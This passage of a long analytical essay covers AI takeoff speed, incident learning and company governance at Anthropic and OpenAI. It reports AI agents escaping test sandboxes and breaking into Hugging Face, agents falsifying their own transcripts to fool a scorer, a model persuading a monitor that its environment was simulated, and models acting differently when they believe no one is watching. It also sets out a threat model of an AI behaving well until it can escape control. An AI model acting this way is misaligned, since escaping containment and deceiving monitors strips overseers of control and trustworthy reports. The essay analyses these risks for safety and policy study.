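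But there were warnings before the Hugging Face attack. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape a sealed environment and send a message, and that the model did so and then went beyond what it had been asked to do. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The industry responded much more urgently once an outside company was the victim. Learning this way is harmful because it requires a victim each time, and people may also get used to repeated incidents.

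It also matters that these failures were mild. According to Anthropic, its models only tried to solve the exercises they were given, and never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. OpenAI's agents attempted much more, but OpenAI could still shut them down, restrict access to the research model and rebuild the affected systems.

### Failures that hide or can't be undone

Air crash investigators rely on a flight recorder that the aircraft cannot edit, but OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. They found a technique that made it appear that an agent had run one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not investigators. But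 investigators read the same transcripts, so the same techniques may fool them too.

Monitors are vulnerable too. Anthropic tested whether its new system for reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have caught the first three incidents. It missed the worst one because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that its answer was a private note, against 13% otherwise. These effects are modest, and these models mostly write down what they are doing. A more capable system that didn't could fail many times without anyone noticing, and speeding up the rest of the learning process would not fix that.

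The survivability condition is even harder to meet. Other dangerous industries try to learn about disasters from smaller failures of the same kind. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at 9% power, and they recovered. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake at 97% power, and part of the core melted. The industry could have learned nearly everything it needed to know from Davis-Besse, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

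Learning from incidents could work for AI as long as serious failures look like larger versions of mild ones. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic says its incidents were more severe cases of faults it had already described in earlier models, not a new kind of misalignment. If that pattern continues, each generation of models gives some warning about the next, and learning quickly from incidents is very valuable.

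Learning from incidents could fail with superhuman agents, though. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent that wanted to escape human control, and could predict that people would catch it and retrain it, would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. Its first visible failure might then be irreversible. A twenty-year takeoff would have this problem as much as a six-month one. A slow takeoff would give people more time to find other evidence, such as signs of deception inside the model, but it would not provide the survivable accident that learning from incidents requires.

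Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the structure can withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. AI developers also test models before release to catch problems early, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect the misalignment it found in July. The company has since added tests based on the incidents. In its simulated replication of the Mythos 5 case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour in the real world. Engineers testing a wing don't face this problem, because a wing can't recognise a test and behave differently.

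## Does gradual progress teach institutions, or accustom them to risk?

A slow takeoff would give people many failures to learn from. But most of those failures would do little lasting harm, and people who have seen many of them may start to assume that the next one will be harmless too.

### The hopeful view

Many stories about AI catastrophe assume that humanity will do little about the danger until it is too late. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thinks this assumption made sense when people imagined a small team building superintelligence in a basement, because outsiders would have had nothing to regulate. He expects companies to release increasingly powerful systems on a large scale, people to worry about losing control as they see what these systems do, and governments to respond with stricter and broader rules.

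He is optimistic because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI improves noticeably over years, which leaves time to demonstrate and study its failures, and because people naturally care about not being killed. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as questioning many slightly altered copies of a model in the hope that one is honest.

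Barnett's essay recounts a disagreement about how people would respond to an alarming incident. Marius Hobbhahn had imagined a future in which AI causes one disaster after another and the public forgets each as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened by a disaster caused by a new technology that grows more powerful every year. Events in 2026 have so far supported Schubert, since California was still working on its response four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

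Other evidence is less encouraging. President Biden's executive order on AI safety was one of Barnett's main signs of progress, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, even though AI had become much more capable since Biden issued it. Barnett worries more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. He cites a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who copied nothing unlawfully, and that may have discouraged research on cryptography.

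People who expect gradual progress can still worry about the outcome. Christiano had long expected people to make AI safe as it gradually improved, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings between them to keep hot gas from escaping. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

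The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because it looked like a case of managers knowingly breaking the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Her term for what happened is the normalisation of deviance: an organisation comes to treat repeated breaches of its own safety limits as acceptable because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. At NASA it worked as a cycle:

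1. Engineers found signs of danger, such as damaged O-rings.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence and often tried a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty.
4. NASA officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back.

Each NASA review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted. The agency's standard went from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without anyone deciding to make it risky.

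Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why competent engineers missed this. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so strange that a repeat seemed unlikely. Later, damage became so common that it seemed normal. Senior officials knew about the O-rings, but they depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so every level of review passed on the same conclusion. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for their budget and couldn't run independent tests.

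The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

People can learn even less from a clean record with AI, because each new model differs from the last. Suppose a company's first release has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the risk doubles with every release. The chance that the first seven releases all avoid disaster is about 88%. The company would therefore probably have a perfect record when it released its eighth model, which would have a 12.8% chance of causing a disaster.

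A disaster does not necessarily end the habit either. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but left safety staff at its centres dependent on money from the activities they were supposed to check. Vaughan found that later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other reforms. Foam had been coming loose for years before a piece struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch in 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that people inside NASA would resist its recommendations.

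Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies work under similar conditions. Companies compete hard, treat uneventful releases as proof of safety, and often separate the people who find a danger from those who decide on a release. As at NASA, people who urge caution have to prove that a release is unsafe, when those who want the release should have to prove that it is safe.

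Some testimony supports this. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he said that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). The OpenAI staff who advised in June that a test could continue despite a security alert also behaved as Vaughan's theory predicts, but a single decision could just be a mistake. Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence would look much the same if the companies were learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI researchers know far more about this danger than NASA's engineers did.

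### When the regulator depends on the company

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it is meant to regulate. It can happen without bribes. As a technology advances, companies hire most of the people who understand it, so officials have to ask the companies for test results, explanations and staff. After some years, officials may stop checking what the companies tell them. Meanwhile, the industry gets richer and can spend more on influencing the next set of rules. All of this takes time, so a longer takeoff gives capture more chance to happen.

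Even aviation, which learns from accidents unusually well, has suffered from this. When Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737, it added software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees did much of the safety work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. Two of the new aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in a similar position because they write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. They add that each year of progress widens the gap between what the companies can assess and what outsiders can.

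AI companies have also become much more active in politics. OpenAI spent about $260,000 lobbying the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

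A wealthy industry doesn't always win, but it can afford to keep trying, and state legislators have to defend the same laws each time. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure against state AI laws from a budget bill. By the end of the year, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* was covering a revived push to override state rules.

Capture can also produce stricter rules. A large company may welcome expensive testing requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford, so support for regulation doesn't prove that a company is putting safety first.

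### When society can't afford to stop

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a third way slow progress could go wrong, even without an accident or a hostile AI. David Krueger, whose economic argument for sociotechnical safety appeared earlier, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

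AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments in several steps. Companies that let AI make decisions act faster and more cheaply than rivals that keep people in charge, so the more cautious companies lose business. Young people stop training for jobs that seem likely to disappear. After some years, few people can do the work without AI, and switching it off would shut down hospitals or payment systems. The government also comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their people.

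Some remedies would make the dependence worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would starve, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

This danger is much greater in a long takeoff. A society can't replace its accountants and stop training new ones in six months, but it could in fifteen years. Good accident investigation wouldn't help much, because each step might work as intended.

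Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people noticing what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has already happened. This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but conflict wouldn't necessarily produce good policy. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, worries that lost jobs and international tension would damage political institutions just before they had to decide what to do about superintelligence. With so many alarms at once, officials might not be able to tell which mattered.

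### What Covid-19 suggests

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated whether the Covid-19 pandemic resembled a slow takeoff. Those who thought it did pointed out that governments had the supposed advantages of gradual progress and mostly wasted them. Governments could have learned from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most didn't stock up on masks or expand testing. People also took a long time to agree that the virus was serious, and in March some were still comparing it to flu.

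Others thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because a new virus appeared suddenly, whereas people would live with increasingly capable AI for years. They noted that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for Covid-19 but might be fast enough for AI. They also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI improved, so lessons from weak systems should carry over to strong ones. The critics replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had been earlier warnings, and that the shortage of masks had been easy to foresee.

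In early March 2020, COVID-19 cases in many European countries were doubling about every three days, so a government that delayed for three weeks faced 128 times as many cases. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 13% in three weeks. The slow response that March, considered separately from the preparations before it, is therefore weak evidence about AI unless takeoff turns out to be extremely fast.

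The neglect before 2020 is more worrying. Experts had predicted a pandemic for years and the basic preparations were cheap, but most governments didn't make them. Some of the exceptions had suffered from an earlier outbreak. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020. Taiwan had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS. Countries that had only watched these outbreaks learned much less. If AI incidents work the same way, a break-in at one American company may change how that company and California behave without teaching much to governments elsewhere.

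### One cliff or many small steps

A danger with one sharp threshold may be easier to stop than one that grows gradually. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They also checked whether collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could create something catastrophic. In both cases it was clear when the danger would begin, so somebody had to answer the question before then.

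These examples are weaker than they look, because both checks gave reassuring results and both projects went ahead. Nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the result had been worrying. The examples do show that a clear threshold encourages people to check.

Small steps are easier to approve. If a project takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A company that proposed a single experiment with a 39% chance of catastrophe would face an outcry, but a committee might approve each of the 50 steps after a short meeting.

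In principle, small steps are still safer because people can stop partway if something looks wrong. But this helps only if someone is willing to stop, and people may become less willing as more steps go well.

Companies can build their own thresholds into a gradual process. In a frontier safety framework, a company names a level of capability at which it must add safeguards or halt. This works only if the company doesn't move the threshold when it gets there.

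### Are people getting used to AI?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50% in 2025. Concern jumped once and then stayed about the same for two years while AI improved enormously. If the public were learning to fear AI, concern should have kept growing, and if people were getting used to it, concern should have fallen, so neither explanation fits well.

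In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the 64% included people who wanted an outright ban. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, was campaigning for a ban at the time. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't choose the status quo, even those who were unsure. One poll also can't show whether opinion is changing.

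People inside and around the industry have become more vocal. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories in effect accuse Anthropic of both habituation and capture. They say the company is racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

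The signatories disagree about much else. They include Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. This breadth supports Jedlička's view that people will resist. The statement didn't deter investors, though. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering the next day raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever for such an offering. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by then or soon after, but many more people now have savings that would lose value if a government restricted the company.

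### A test for learning

How an institution responds when it reaches one of its own limits is better evidence of whether it is learning or getting used to risk than what people say about AI. It can enforce the limit, tighten it, loosen it or redefine it so that it no longer applies. Enforcement is the clearest good sign, because a limit that never stops anything may not be a real limit.

The other responses are harder to interpret without knowing the reasons for them. Barkett and colleagues suggest that an organisation that is learning changes its rules in response to new safety information, while one that is normalising danger changes them in response to competitors' actions. On this test, loosening a rule can be a sign of learning, as when Congress relaxed its ban on cancer-causing food additives. Tightening a rule can be a bad sign if its main effect is to keep out rivals.

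| Limit | What happened | Main reason | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard for O-ring damage | Redefined, flight after flight | Earlier flights had returned safely | Habituation |
| OpenAI's rules for risky tests, 2026 | Tightened | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Learning |
| AI companies' bans on military use | Loosened, 2024 to 2026 | Companies sought defence contracts | Commercial or political pressure |
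| The EU's duties for high-risk AI | Postponed | Technical standards were late | Poor preparation |
| Biden's executive order on AI | Revoked | A new president took office | A change of political goals |

The military example comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that changed course. A company could have good reasons to work with its country's armed forces, such as a belief that they need the best tools. But changing course for such a reason would reflect new values or circumstances, not a discovery that military AI is safer than the company had thought.

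Competition also pushes companies to loosen their safety commitments. A company that stops development alone may fall behind without reducing the overall risk much, which gives it a reasonable argument for relaxing its limits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* points out that looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. Each company's argument for relaxing its limits may be correct even as the industry becomes more dangerous.

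Outsiders can apply the test only if they know when a company has reached a limit. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of companies' published policies with the dates of incidents and rival releases. This would catch a company that rewrites its policy, but not one that stops following its policy without changing it. To catch that, outsiders would need a record of each time the company reached a limit, who decided what to do and what evidence they had. Vaughan could reconstruct nine years of NASA's decisions because the agency kept such records, but she did so after the Challenger disaster. In a takeoff of a few months, a company might reach its most important limits only once or twice, too few times for anyone to see a pattern.

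## Who governs AI if the fastest progress happens inside a few companies?

When a company reaches one of its safety limits, its own staff are the first to know. In a software-only takeoff, which leaves few outward signs, they might be the only people who know for months. Since each model helps to build the next, a regulator who waited for a product launch would probably be inspecting a model the company had already replaced.

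Most legal duties still apply mainly to released models. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers released models, and internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI sets its main thresholds in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, parts of which go beyond what the law requires. Company rules are therefore the main constraint on a model between the end of training and its release to customers.

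### What company governance consists of

Governance inside these companies usually centers on a frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other arrangements help apply the framework's thresholds or check that they have been applied.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Names an ability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks alone, that calls for extra safeguards | The company decides how to measure the ability |
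| Risk report | Assesses the company's current models every few months | The company may have better models by the time it publishes |
| Safety case | Gives evidence that one model is safe enough for one use | The people who want to go ahead may write it |
| Review before internal use | Checks a model before staff start working with it | Staff want the better tool |
| Power to halt | Stops a training run, a test or a model | Somebody has to be willing to use it |
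| Board | Can overrule executives | Directors depend on executives for information |
| Staff dissent | Reveals dangers that managers missed or played down | Employees can lose their jobs |
| Outside review | Gives the public a judgement from people who don't work for the company | The company controls what the reviewers see |

Safety cases and risk reports both contain arguments about danger, but a company writes a safety case before it takes a step, so a weak argument can prevent the step. A risk report usually describes models that staff are already using, so a weak argument in it leads mainly to criticism.

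### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It now relies more on disclosure, including regular risk reports. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement listed the February change among their complaints.

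By Barkett and colleagues' test, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause looks more like a response to competition than to new safety information. Anthropic's argument may still be correct, but the promise was useful because it settled the decision before anyone knew how much the company would lose by pausing. Without it, executives have to decide at the time, perhaps with a rival about to release a better model. The withdrawal in February also showed that the promise had been weaker than it looked, since the company could drop it without anyone's permission.

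The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra sets out the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

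In its securities filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such filings, so the company had a strong reason to word this one carefully. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, given METR's estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Her reading is reasonable, but the two measurements don't quite match. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest stretch was 20% faster than the average, progress at twice the average rate would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. However, Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause, and both conditions are fairly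 easy to meet. Anthropic decides which baseline to use and what counts as plausible, and it has the most to lose if the threshold is met.

### One risk report, two versions

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of a 2025 trial. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had released by that summer and judged the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

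A year of reports has shown why outside reviews are useful. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed in May because it had other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

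Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post for security specialists, lists what had changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests.

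The part on misalignment reads like a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to secretly sabotage its work. It thinks a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across the board without the company knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends much more on the models being well-behaved or limited than on the company catching them if they aren't. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment. Claude may spot mistakes that people miss, but if it were misaligned, it would be a poor judge of whether Claude is misaligned.

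METR published its response on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was due mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

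If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, the assessment goes out of date as they improve. If capability doubled every four months, Anthropic's models would have become about 1.7 times as capable between 15 July, the report's coverage date, and 20 October, when METR published this review. A company relying on safeguards would also have to keep improving them, but it could at least test them against stronger models.

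The public and private versions also differed on whether AI had doubled the pace of research. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had not yet done so. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR therefore saw a less certain answer than the public did. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

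In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this 113 days after the report's coverage date. That delay makes an early warning less useful, because at one doubling every four months, Anthropic's models would have become nearly twice as capable in that time.

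### How much can outside reviewers see?

METR's terms for working with Anthropic have become more generous, though not steadily. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to use the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, one staff interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

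From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
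|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | The model for ten business days, and information that Anthropic supplied | Review and edit it, with METR approving the result |
| Review of misalignment risk (October) | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
| Research acceleration (November) | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact it, which it did to most of the most informative evidence |
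| Embedded team (from October) | Nearly everything the company's own risk team sees | No veto over publishing risk analysis |

More access has sometimes meant that METR can publish less. In early 2026, METR published the full summary of its pilot review of four companies and stated that, apart from any exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions on commercial grounds and cited the company's concern about helping rivals go faster. That is a real safety concern, but it also means that the argument for hiding evidence of a takeoff gets stronger as the evidence improves.

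*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives. Gyges also says that METR's people have close social ties with people at AI companies, and an accountant with similar ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

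The objection about authority is the most serious. METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly and plainly, so its social ties haven't silenced it. But METR can only publish its criticism, whereas a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, as Bot Mutiny reports. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report, which would let at least some public officials see the evidence without revealing it to rivals.

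Even an auditor with access to every document at Anthropic would have to judge how likely a hidden fault is, much as the company's own staff do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing companies' safety claims before there is much to audit. Companies seldom make claims precise enough to disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that the model learned to pass the test in training.

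### OpenAI stops, and stops again

OpenAI has shown how quickly a company can halt its work. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. By 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

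OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored, and many research projects paused under these measures were still waiting to restart in August. The company said it needed to go beyond its existing Preparedness Framework, so it slowed down more than its written rules clearly required. Executives used their discretion in favour of safety this time, but staff and outsiders can't count on them to do so again.

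Anthropic took a different view that month, citing its new risk report to argue that a pause was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Cotra notes that by September Anthropic too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. METR found the risk report inadequate in October.

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also now uses safety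 cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

Halting takes 35 seconds, so most of the delay comes before the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity, and staff then have up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm, so the process could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the break-in took days. It might be too slow for an agent that could copy itself to an outside server in minutes, because a halt order only reaches jobs that OpenAI runs. The process also depends on the monitors detecting the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as it worked up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has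 not verified this.

The review before staff use could be the most important of these changes in a software-only takeoff, because staff use is how a model starts to speed up its successor. Staff use can also be the first realistic test of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A good review can therefore limit how many people use a new model and what the model can access, but it can't replace what the company learns from using it.

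Both of OpenAI's pauses were short. If a company's capability doubles every four months and it stops completely for two weeks, it ends up about 8% behind where it would have been. Companies can tolerate that, particularly when their rivals are also slowing down. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop and will accept some setback for safety, but they give little evidence of whether it would stop for six months while a competitor carried on.

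### Who can object from inside?

On 1 October, the day the September pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said the researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It did not identify the information or the outside AI safety organisation with which they had allegedly shared it.

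The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

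Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, since a company that holds dangerous secrets has to control who shares them, and even a well-meant leak can do harm. The company may also have used a vague rule to remove people who were inconvenient. The company could settle much of this by having an independent reviewer examine what the three shared and publish a finding without the sensitive details.

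Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly. An outside reviewer depends on employees to explain documents and mention any it wasn't given. If employees don't know exactly what they may tell METR, saying little is safest. The researchers said that communications about the dismissals had already made staff at OpenAI less willing to disagree openly. SB 53 offers limited help because it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate, and METR is neither of these.

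### Boards

Directors can overrule executives without risking their careers in the same way, and both companies have unusual arrangements meant to encourage this. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows the restructuring, requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A safety committee can also halt a release, but that power is less useful against models OpenAI never plans to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

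Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed two of the report's sections anyway, so the trust's inaction did little harm this time.

Boards also work slowly compared with the events they oversee. A board that meets every three months would meet twice during a six-month takeoff and depend on managers to tell it what had happened in between, as NASA's senior officials depended on the engineers who ran the shuttle programme. Directors could ask for weekly figures on how much AI is speeding up research, or for direct contact with outside evaluators, but they would have to arrange this before the takeoff.

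### Who decides what counts as crossing the line?

The record at both companies weakens the second premise of the argument from speed, that each round of adjustment takes years. Company governance could be adjusted several times during a takeoff that lasted only a year.

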